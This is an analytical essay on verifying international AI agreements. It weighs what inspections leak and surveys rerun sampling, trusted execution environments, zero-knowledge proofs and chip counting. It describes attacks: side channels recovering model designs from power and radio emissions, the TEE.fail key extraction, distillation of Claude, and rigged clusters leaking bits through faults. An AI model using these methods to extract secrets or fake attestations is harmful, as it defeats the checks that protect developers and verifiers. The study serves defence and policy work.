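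How much computing power a country has is more the government's secret than the company's, and a few numbers would reveal it. IFP, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. A government in China's position might not want inspectors to confirm exactly how little it has, just as Khrushchev did not want them to see Soviet weakness. IFP also says Washington has done too little to stop the smuggling of restricted American chips into China. Inspectors who recorded the chips' serial numbers could help trace the smugglers. A Chinese host could be complying with an AI agreement and still want to hide where its chips came from, as Iraq hid its illicit purchases of conventional arms.

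### What each kind of inspection exposes

A visit to a data centre mostly exposes computing capacity. Inspectors who count chips also see how the host connects, powers and cools them. Daley argues that they could learn from this how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so a visit adds more information about a building's interior than its location.

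Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns which chips less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used, because a competitor cannot build a model from an ownership record. They concede that an enemy could use such a record to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because each superpower could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Iran had none when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites it had declared.

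Logs of chip activity reveal more about research. Even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, according to Daley, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could combine this data with satellite images, publications and information about hiring. It could also store the data until better AI systems can extract more from it. The host cannot know how much those systems will extract, so it has some reason to assume the worst.

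A power meter produces a single stream of numbers, but a network tap copies the data passing between chips, which can include parts of the model itself. Baker and colleagues note that taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key, either of which could weaken the developer's own security. They also warn that a tap or sensor could have a hidden function, as UNSCOM's camera relays reportedly did.

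Code review exposes algorithmic secrets most directly. A person or a machine has to examine what the developer did to check that a training run followed the rules. The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would include the training code, data and weights, though all of this would pass through equipment designed to keep it confidential. Interviews carry a similar risk even if inspectors never see the code, because an engineer who has to explain why a model needed so little computing power may have to describe the trick that made it possible.

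### What power use and radio emissions reveal

A side channel is a physical trace of computing, such as power use or timing, from which someone can infer hidden details. Inspectors would like to use side channels to check what chips are doing, but spies would also like to use them to learn how a model works.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether inspectors could use such a signal to tell what a chip was doing. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. In each, the chip trained or ran one of 17 public models, or did one of 25 other things, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. Their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Always guessing "training" would have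 been right 55% of the time.

The probe took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate 256-fold, so an inspectorate could use a much cruder meter. Their software relied partly on how often the pattern of power use repeats. During training, this gives a rough idea of how long each step takes, which a developer might prefer to keep secret.

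Crude readings can also reveal a model's design. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used software that lets any customer sharing a chip see its power use and temperature. They took about seven readings a second for two minutes at a time on an Nvidia A40. From these, their system identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and basic design features, such as the number of layers, with 100% accuracy.

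Those figures are less alarming than they seem, because the system only had to pick from a short list of small models whose power use it had already studied. To identify an unreleased model, a spy would first have to build imitations of it and hope that one was close. Nvidia still told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers doing sensitive work should switch these readings off. Inspectors who relied on the readings would need the host to leave them on.

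Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, went further and reconstructed model designs that were new to their system. They used an antenna to pick up radio emissions from five high-end consumer graphics cards, at distances of up to six metres and through walls. Over 141,000 trials, they identified the number and types of a model's layers with 97.6% accuracy and the settings of each layer with 94.0%. When they trained the system on one generation of cards and tested it on another, accuracy on the layers fell to about 70%. The system also performed poorly on unconventional designs missing from its training examples.

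Xiao and colleagues left models that run across several chips for future work. The largest models run this way, in halls where thousands of other chips also emit signals. So nobody has shown that a visitor with an antenna in a backpack could read the design of a leading model in a data centre, though a host would still be sensible to search visitors' bags.

Weights are far harder to recover. Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from a two-layer network on a small Nvidia board by holding a probe right beside the exposed chip. They also detected some leakage from a language model on a graphics card a metre away, behind glass, but they describe this work as exploratory. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist who reviewed the field for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, concluded that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of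 parameters. He thinks attackers should instead look for coarser facts, such as how many weights are zero, and use them to train an imitation.

Researchers have had more success with customers' text, which is short and often predictable. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes extracting prompts and answers from the electromagnetic emissions of small devices outside data centres. A chip in a data centre often serves many customers at once, which would probably make their text harder to recover.

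A power meter for a whole building would reveal less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for signs of training in a data centre's total power use, where one dominant job runs on top of many smaller ones. The method is promising because most details of a single model should be lost in that total, but its tests used simulated power data because real recordings were not available.

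### Copying a model from its answers

Some inspections would involve questioning a model to see whether it has dangerous abilities. Someone who has the answers can also train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The second model does not get the original's weights, but it can learn some of the same skills with much less computing.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this to its model Claude. It said they had used thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes OpenAI's description of methods that generate artificial training data, clean it on a large scale and then train the copy to prefer better answers.

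It is less clear how much the copying helps. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months and cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add another seven. The America First Policy Institute argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because each is copied from the latest American one. But a steady gap could also come from a stable difference in computing power, or from ideas that take a few months to spread.

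The institute adds that China lacks the chips to keep up on its own. But according to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand. Copying probably helps, but the seven-month figure comes from an industry with a stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, has lobbied for action against distillation and for tighter limits on China's access to computing.

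Inspectors would need far fewer answers from a model than someone trying to copy it. If they asked 10,000 questions, they would collect less than 1% of what Anthropic says the Chinese companies took. Anyone can question a released model by paying for it, so an inspection adds little to the danger. An unreleased model is more sensitive because rivals cannot yet question it, and they would learn what it can do from even a small set of answers.

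### What an algorithmic secret is worth

Estimates of what algorithmic secrets are worth vary widely. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* claimed that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. It warned that anyone could pick up such secrets at a San Francisco party, and that crucial ones would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed and IFP still sees an American lead, so either the leak did not happen or it did not close the gap.

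AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats computing power as much more important. In its scenario, China steals algorithmic secrets and the weights of finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too few good chips. This is a careful forecast, not a measurement of what any stolen secret did.

IFP says that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. At a tenfold rate, a trick that halves the computing needed is worth 3.6 months of ordinary progress, and one that saves 30% is worth about two months. An inspector who read a company's whole code base might learn several such tricks, and three that each halved the computing needed would together be worth almost 11 months, more than the whole American lead. These rough figures are probably too high for most leaks, since a rival may already know some of the tricks or be about to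 find them, and would need time to make them work in its own systems.

Many secrets also spread without an inspection. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, researchers changing jobs, and reconstruction from public information as ways this happens. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, several laboratories followed with their own.

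These cases leave out any trick that no rival has rediscovered, so secrets may usually last longer than the cases suggest.

Epoch AI also suggests that laboratories work harder on an idea once they know that somebody else has made it work. An inspection could reveal that an idea works without revealing anything about the method. For example, if inspectors confirmed that a company had trained an unusually capable model with very little computing, its rivals would learn that this was possible.

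Many employees already know parts of a recipe. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited by OpenAI as contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 credited by Google DeepMind for Gemini. Any of them could take ideas to a new employer, so a handful of inspectors would add only slightly to the number of people who might talk. But a host would fear that an inspector would report to a foreign government, which an engineer who moves to another American company does not usually do.

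### How much the leading companies already know

IFP makes the best case that sharing would do little harm. It wants companies to publish more about how AI research works, including how abilities improve with computing and how to divide computing between stages of training. It argues that most or all leading companies in the United States and China probably know these industry-wide figures already, so publishing them would hardly change the balance between the two countries. Such openness was once normal. In 2020 OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed measurements of how models improve with scale.

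This is plausible, because companies with similar products must have solved many of the same problems. But IFP offers the claim as a judgement, without comparing what the companies know, and makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. IFP is also discussing what companies might choose to publish. A company can leave its best ideas out of a publication, but an inspector reading its code would see the well-known methods and the new ones together, and might not be able to tell them apart.

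The argument is also stronger for an agreement between the two leading countries than for a large international inspectorate. Knowledge shared by every leading company in California and Beijing could still be valuable to a company in a third country, and an inspector from that country would have reason to remember it.

### Which fears are justified

The fear of losing algorithmic secrets through code review or interviews is well supported. An inspector would need no special device to learn them, and a few ideas could save a competitor months of work, even if most of what the inspector saw was already common knowledge. Governments are also right to think that inspections would reveal their computing capacity, since many of the proposed inspections are designed to measure it.

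The evidence does not suggest that inspectors could steal a large model's weights using a power meter that measures only power, or copy a model already on sale by asking it a few thousand test questions. It is still uncertain whether readings from a working data centre would reveal a leading model's design, because the successful experiments used single chips and much smaller models. A state therefore has a much better excuse for refusing to let inspectors read its developers' code than for refusing a simple power meter, provided that it can check what is inside the meter.

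## Technical ways to check AI development without revealing models or code

An inspector who reads a developer's code may remember what is in it, so most technical proposals have a computer read it instead and tell the inspectors only whether the developer followed the rules. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, points out that a program, unlike a human inspector, can be checked down to the last byte to confirm that it keeps and transmits nothing extra. Hardware is harder to trust than code, because nobody can rule out a hidden circuit in a modern chip. Engineers have built several parts of a system that would work despite this problem, but not a complete one.

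### Rerunning a sample of the work

One of the most complete designs is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026. It assumes the hardest case, in which two rival governments can each mount the best cyberattacks in the world. The prover owns the chips and must show that it complies with the agreement, and the verifier checks. If the United States and China made such an agreement, each would be the prover in its own data centres and the verifier in the other's.

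Suppose the agreement lets a data centre run only approved models. A check would go as follows.

1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves each group of chips. They turn every small batch of data into a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The verifier stores the hashes. The prover keeps the data itself, along with a list of what each part was, such as an answer to a customer.
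3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the data centre over a one-way optical link.
4. The prover loads the matching data into a sealed cluster, a small group of computers whose every connection both sides watch. The cluster confirms that the data fits the hashes.
5. The cluster runs the declared model on the same input and checks that it gets the same output. It also checks that the model is on the approved list.
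6. If everything matches, the cluster releases a pass. If something is wrong, it can also release the hashes of the suspicious data.
7. The operators wipe the cluster's memory. One way to prove that they have done so is to fill it with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces. A computer that had secretly kept space for something else could not hold all the random data, so it would answer some requests wrongly or late. The draft estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of chips, and hours for its disks.

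The prover must commit to the hashes before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot alter only the records that will be checked. Hashes hide long records well, but a verifier could work out a short, predictable record by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the prover's hash. The prover therefore needs to add random data to such records before hashing them.

The hardest part to build is a cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that the two sides physically secure together, but Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing "a tall order". The working draft avoids the problem by using three clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three sit in the prover's building and receive the same data, and no result leaves unless their outputs match. If the verifier had rigged its cluster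 to send out a secret, the prover would see that its output differed from the others. If the prover had rigged its own cluster to approve everything, its output would not match that of the verifier's cluster. The only parts both sides need to understand are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters that copy a beam of light and diodes that let light through in one direction.

AI chips are too complicated for either government to be sure they haven't been rigged, even if it buys them itself. In the draft's design, a small, simple computer therefore gives the chips the input of a calculation but withholds the result that the prover claimed, so that a rigged chip cannot fake a match.

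The prover can guard against a tap with a hidden function by recomputing every hash from its own copy of the data and checking whether the tap has sent anything else. The prover's equipment then resends the signal at a time the prover chooses, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light, and the verifier checks that the hashes have not changed. This kind of check might have exposed the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays, if the relays also transmitted what the antennas picked up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a tap in more detail. It is still only a design, though a small team could probably build a demonstration device in a few months.

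The draft aims for all this equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are the designer's requirements, not measured costs.

### How many records the verifier has to check

If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the false ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% false records and 300 checks, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same 300 checks would be enough for a data centre of any size, because the result doesn't depend on the total number of records.

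Smaller violations take more checks to detect. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is 3 divided by the share of false records.

A state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape every check, so the risk of a single discovery may be enough to deter it. But sampling is poorly suited to catching the small experiments that Scher describes, which may use fewer than eight chips. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, eight would do 0.004% of the work, so the verifier would need roughly 75,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false record from them. Verifying a limit on large training runs could take far fewer checks than verifying a restriction on research.

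Sampling also covers only what the taps recorded, and a data centre the verifier does not know about produces no hashes. The draft leaves this problem aside, and one of its readers objected that the design therefore needs a separate way to track chips.

### What a pass or a fail gives away

A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit of information, the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry. If the verifier was already 99% sure that the prover would pass, it learns only about 0.08 bits on average. The warhead test was similar, since an honest host's result was known in advance.

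Nobody could copy a large model's weights at one bit per inspection, but a single bit can reveal whether a developer uses a particular technique. A dishonest verifier could write the checking software to fail any developer that uses the technique. To prevent this, both sides have to read and sign the software before the clusters will run it.

The verifier could also make its own cluster malfunction on purpose. Suppose the cluster gives a wrong answer whenever a certain digit of the secret data is 1. The three clusters then disagree and produce no verdict, from which the verifier can infer the digit. Each incident leaks one bit. The draft suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before someone investigates, but it does not propose a number.

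The one-bit limit applies only to the official answer. The clusters handle model weights and customers' text, which their radio emissions and power fluctuations could reveal. Researchers have recovered secrets from such signals in the laboratory. The draft acknowledges that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. However, the three clusters might fit into three server racks, which are much easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre.

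More detailed verdicts leak more information. If the clusters reported separately on each of 300 records, they could disclose up to 300 bits, and identifying one suspicious record among a million takes about 20 bits. The two sides will want some of this detail when a check fails, because an innocent prover cannot respond to a bare "fail" without knowing what caused it.

### When an honest prover fails

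Checking a calculation by rerunning it works only if it gives the same result both times. AI chips add many numbers in parallel and round as they go, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result. If such differences were normal, a cheat could blame a mismatch on them or use the last digits to send out hidden messages.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a verifier can use modern software for running models to reproduce results exactly if it knows a few facts, including the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was split between chips and how many requests the chips handled together. The prover can disclose these facts inside the sealed cluster without the verifier's staff seeing them. The demonstration used Qwen3 4B, which is far smaller than the leading models, and the rerun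 had not been optimized for speed.

Training is harder to repeat. A reader of the working draft objected that each step of training depends on the one before, and that a single component behaving inconsistently anywhere in the software would keep the results from matching. The author suggested starting with checks on how developers run their models, and testing finished models until checks on training are ready. A verifier could rerun short stretches of training from saved copies of the model, but nobody has shown that this works reliably at the scale of a leading developer. This gap is serious because many proposed agreements would limit training in particular.

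Some rules also require judgement. To enforce a ban on using AI for cyberattacks, the clusters would need software that can tell an attack from ordinary security work. The draft suggests having AI systems read the records and decide. If they wrongly flagged one honest record in a thousand, 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms. The draft calls for the prover to disclose more and more until the cause of an alarm is clear, so an innocent state would gradually give up the secrets the design was meant to protect. Another reader pointed out that a guilty state could hide among the false alarms. It seems better to begin with rules that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a model is on the approved list.

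### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would rely on more than one method. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it in full.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Log what each chip does, for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
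| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with what the developer declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors outside the chips | Check that declared work accounts for measurements such as power use | Probably needs trusted clusters to rerun the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
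| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Let each state gather its own evidence | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, but a state that fears spies would probably object to them most. Interviews can expose training methods, a whistleblower programme run by foreigners can look like a way to recruit informants, and national intelligence is espionage by definition. The three layers that use equipment could protect secrets much better, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems.

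Extra layers of verification make cheating harder, but they also bring more devices and people near the secrets. A state worried about leaks might reasonably accept two well-tested layers and refuse the other four. The choice matters because some layers work best together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone leave considerable room for hidden computing.

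### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that runs code the chip's owner cannot read or alter. The chip reports which code it ran and signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Two parties that distrust each other can agree on a program, check the signed report and then send their secrets into the sealed area.

Leading developers are known to have tried only one method of hiding their own models from inspectors. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes its use in a safety test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, carried out with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions. Inspectors would also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that knew them could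 train its model to pass.

Such a test proves that the agreed questions went to the model in the sealed area, but not that customers use the same model. To check this, Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the code and weights are identical to those used in training or deployment. The test reveals whatever results the two sides agree to release. It costs little if the developer's chips already have the feature, as many recent ones do.

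An AI system in a sealed area could also replace a human code reviewer. Scher discusses a reviewer that would tell inspectors only what it found about compliance. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes one that reads private files and answers questions about them, such as whether the code implements the algorithm described in a paper. It can reply only true, false, unsure or error, so each reply reveals at most two bits. A limit on the number of questions keeps the total to about 80 bits per session, enough for 40 questions.

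Eighty bits is equal to just ten typed characters, but 40 well-chosen answers could describe the main features of a training method. The figure is an upper limit based on the number of possible replies. It doesn't measure how much a clever questioner would learn, which depends on what the questioner already knows. A prover would want to approve the questions as well as limit their number. The files might also contain text written to mislead the AI reviewer, so the verifier has reason to doubt its answers too.

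The main objection to trusted execution environments is that someone with physical access can break into them. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Because the encryption always turned the same data at the same place in memory into the same encrypted output, the recordings helped them work out the secret keys that Intel's processors use to sign reports. They also showed that an attacker with such a key could pass off unprotected work on Nvidia's AI chips as protected. The chipmakers Intel and AMD responded that they do not design trusted execution environments to resist physical attacks.

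In an AI inspection, the prover would have the machines in its own building. A prover with a stolen key could sign a false report and pass any test. If the machine were somewhere else, whoever held it might be able to read the model. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 overview from the American institute that published Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Cooperating companies can reasonably use these environments now. For rival governments, they are useful as extra protection for machines that both sides already guard.

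### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed cluster unnecessary. The prover would do the calculation on its own machines, so no device that the verifier controlled would handle secret information. The prover would then produce a mathematical proof that it had done the calculation correctly, which the verifier could check without seeing the model or the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs about running a model from proofs about training one. A proof about running a model shows that an answer came from a model whose hash the prover has already published. A proof of training shows that every update to the weights followed from the declared data and the previous weights. The prover can combine the proofs for each step into one certificate. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops proofs of training for large language models. A small adjustment to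 an existing model is easier to prove because most of its weights stay fixed.

Another method shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on questions chosen by an auditor. This takes much less computing, because the amount needed doesn't grow with the length of the training. But it would do little to enforce a limit on computing, since a model trained with more than the allowed amount could also reach the score.

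Proofs require a lot of computation. According to the working draft, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens, or fragments of words, once. Meta trained its Llama 2 model of that size on two trillion tokens. At zkLLM's speed, proving one pass over all that text would take one chip about 25,000 years, whereas the training itself took about 42 chip-years. This estimate leaves out the calculations that update the weights, which are the larger part of training. Proving a large training run from beginning to end this way would be impractical.

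For running models, proving only a random sample of answers keeps the amount of computation manageable. In the draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, with 100 chips set aside to make proofs. Those 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result, if the trend in zkLLM's tests continued well beyond the sizes it tested.

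Such proofs are becoming less expensive. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced that it had made them practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that its early results came from a single H100 chip, were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and used whole numbers for the main calculations. AI chips normally use rounded decimals, so a proof in whole numbers may not exactly reproduce the output that a network tap recorded.

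Most of the proof systems hide a model's weights but have to publish its design, which may itself be an algorithmic secret. Researchers have built proofs that also hide the design and reveal only the model's approximate size, but these work for a type of network used mainly on images. The proofs also have loopholes. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model used little computation to pass proofs about running a model. Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation that the prover chose to declare, and the prover's other chips could be running undeclared ones.

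### Checks that depend on outside judgement

Some questions about AI cannot be settled by calculation. For example, it may take an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment to judge whether a model's answers would help somebody make a dangerous virus. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call such an outside source an oracle. They proved that no method can provide a zero-knowledge check for every calculation that consults an oracle, even if the prover and the verifier have far more time than the calculation needs.

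Their proof uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones, with *m* columns and 2ᵐ rows. Each row has a secret label of *m* binary digits. The prover claims that at least one row is all zeros, and its secret is that row's label. Anyone who knows the label can confirm the claim by asking the oracle for the row's *m* entries. Without the label, searching for the row is hopeless. If labels have 100 digits, the chance that a given row is all zeros is less than one in 10³⁰.

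A dishonest prover whose table has no such row can pick a row at random and behave exactly as an honest prover would if that row were all zeros. Its messages are the same as the honest prover's, so the verifier can catch it only by querying the oracle about that row, which requires knowing the row's label. A verifier that can catch cheats must therefore also learn the label when the prover is honest, and the label is the secret. Chiesa and colleagues compare this to a drug company that wants to prove a molecule works without disclosing its structure. The analogy fits well, because a partner that ran its own laboratory test would need a sample, which it could analyse to find the structure.

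The result limits general methods, but particular checks may still be possible. Real experiments also follow patterns, unlike a table of random digits. The result does not affect checks that need no outside judgement, such as confirming that a model is on a list or that a training run used the declared amount of computing. It matters most for agreements that ban dangerous abilities, since somebody has to decide which abilities are dangerous.

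Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem if the oracle signs each answer with a secret key. The prover can then consult the oracle in private and prove that it holds signed answers supporting its claim, without showing the verifier the questions or the answers. But an expert who signs the answers still sees the questions, and the verifier has to trust the expert to sign only honest answers. An expert who also worked for a government could leak as much as a seconded inspector.

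### Counting chips and limiting their connections

In the simplest method, which requires no secrets from the developer, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips, look for tampering and leave cameras to confirm that nobody removes chips. MIRI thinks countries could start doing this almost immediately with existing technology. The count proves how many chips a known site holds, which reveals its computing capacity but not the developer's training methods. Inspectors cannot use it to tell what the chips are doing or to find undeclared data centres.

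Counting chips would be less intrusive if they could report their own location. A chip can reply to signals from several servers around the world, and the delays show roughly where it is. Inspectors would learn the region without entering the building. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to restrict what the chips can do without looking at the code. Inspectors would confirm that chips sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A connection of one megabyte a second can carry more than 100,000 words of text each second, so customers would still get their answers. But chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange between groups at that speed would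 take 23 days, and training normally needs many thousands of exchanges.

Scher and Thiergart think limiting connection speeds in data centres needs only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would learn very little else, because they need to check only the cables and the speed of the connections. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works today might be too high in a few years. The limit would also hinder lawful training, so it suits data centres whose owners say they only run finished models.

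### How soon the methods could be ready

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that, apart from counting chips, most methods needed years of research. They made a partial exception for a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. Any attempt to open the enclosure would destroy the chip. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The two years would start when somebody funded the work, and MIRI's 2026 summary still describes secure chips as a research goal.

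The working draft is more ambitious and requires a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already sell. This is a standard for choosing between designs and does not include testing time. Engineers have not yet built some of the parts, including the device that would remove hidden messages from network traffic using fixed circuits with no software. Outside experts would also need to spend a long time trying to break the system, because both governments would rely on it to protect their secrets.

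Baker and colleagues give no dates and say progress depends on funding, pilot projects and tests by skilled attackers. Their caution seems justified. Since 2024 researchers have repeated a small model's calculations exactly and tested a leading company's model without seeing it. Those steps are useful, but each involved a single model and willing participants. An agreement signed soon would have to start with counts, cameras and limits on connections, and add reruns of calculations when the equipment was ready. A government could not plausibly refuse those first checks by claiming they would expose its developers' algorithms.

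## Who would staff AI inspections, supply the equipment and judge a refusal

The members of an AI agreement would have to decide who provides the inspectors to count chips and who provides the equipment to check what the chips do. The United States and China have not announced any negotiations about this. They have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and researchers from both countries have begun to write about verification together.

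### Inspectors from a rival or from an international body

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side knew whom the inspectors worked for, and could examine their equipment on arrival and escort them everywhere. Each side also knew that the other could copy any trick it tried. Even so, in March 1990 Soviet officials sent missiles out of the factory at Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them, because the two governments disagreed about the new X-ray machine. They settled the dispute within weeks.

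The main alternative is an international staff like that of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Neither choice closes all four routes by which an inspection can leak information.

| Route | Inspectors from the rival state | International staff |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector who also works for a government | Certain, but the host expects it and can plan for it | Less likely, but harder to spot |
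| Equipment with a hidden function | The host treats every device as suspect and can retaliate in kind | Staff may bring in a rigged device without knowing it, if a government supplied it |
| Lawful data put to another use | The rival gets all the findings directly | Member governments learn whatever the inspectorate reports to them |
| A hacked inspectorate | Third countries may steal the findings from the rival's agencies | One office holds many countries' secrets |

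An international inspectorate for AI would be harder to staff than one for chemicals. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, and already loses experienced people as a result. An AI inspectorate with the same pay and time limit would struggle to hire anyone who could follow an engineer's explanation of a training method, and those it did hire could later take what they had learned to a developer. Governments could instead lend experts on full pay, but UNSCOM relied on lent staff, and the suspicion that they were spies never went away.

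Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation, modelled on the OPCW, that would rely mostly on remote monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. It would inspect the most important sites routinely, and others when a member asked or the data showed anomalies. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse a powerful one. Fewer inspectors would enter data centres, but the inspectorate would hold more data on its computers.

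Those computers would attract spies. On 13 April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, beside the OPCW's headquarters. The men had pointed an antenna in the boot of their hired car at the building to break into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England and a suspected chemical attack at Douma in Syria, both of which mattered to Russia. The men also had train tickets to Switzerland and had looked up a laboratory there that analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia called the visit routine, which is hard to believe because the Dutch government published photographs of the equipment and a taxi receipt for a journey from a GRU site to a Moscow airport.

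Russia was a member of the OPCW, so it could already read many of the organisation's reports. It evidently wanted more than the OPCW gave its members, and neutral staff are no protection against that. The attempt failed because Dutch intelligence stopped the men, so nobody learned how well the OPCW's own defences would have held. An AI inspectorate would be safest if it stored chip counts, hashes and verdicts but no code or logs, leaving almost nothing worth stealing.

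For an agreement between only the United States and China, inspectors from the rival country seem the better choice. Each government would assume the other's inspectors were spies and prepare accordingly, and neither would have to trust a third party's computer security. An agreement with dozens of members would need international staff, because that many countries could not easily organise inspections of one another. Daley suggests a middle option for the two powers, a technical secretariat that they govern jointly.

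### Chinese suspicion of American chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American legislators for exported chips to report their location. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, and argued in a blog post a few days later that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers.

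China published no evidence of a backdoor, and it had a commercial motive for raising doubts because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its fear had a better basis than Iran's claim about chips in inspectors' shoes. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have barred the export of advanced chips that lacked a way to verify their location. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

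A chip that reports only its region reveals little, but a buyer cannot tell whether the same channel could carry other commands by examining the chip. Americans would have similar doubts about Chinese hardware. If China's data centres switch to Huawei chips, American inspectors will have little reason to trust those chips' reports.

An agreement between the two countries therefore cannot depend on features that either has built into its own chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that several countries would have to jointly audit the hardware and software to be confident that neither contains backdoors. It also describes devices that operators could add to existing data centres, such as tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips. These devices cannot show what the chips are calculating,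 which makes them less useful to inspectors but easier for a host that fears espionage to accept.

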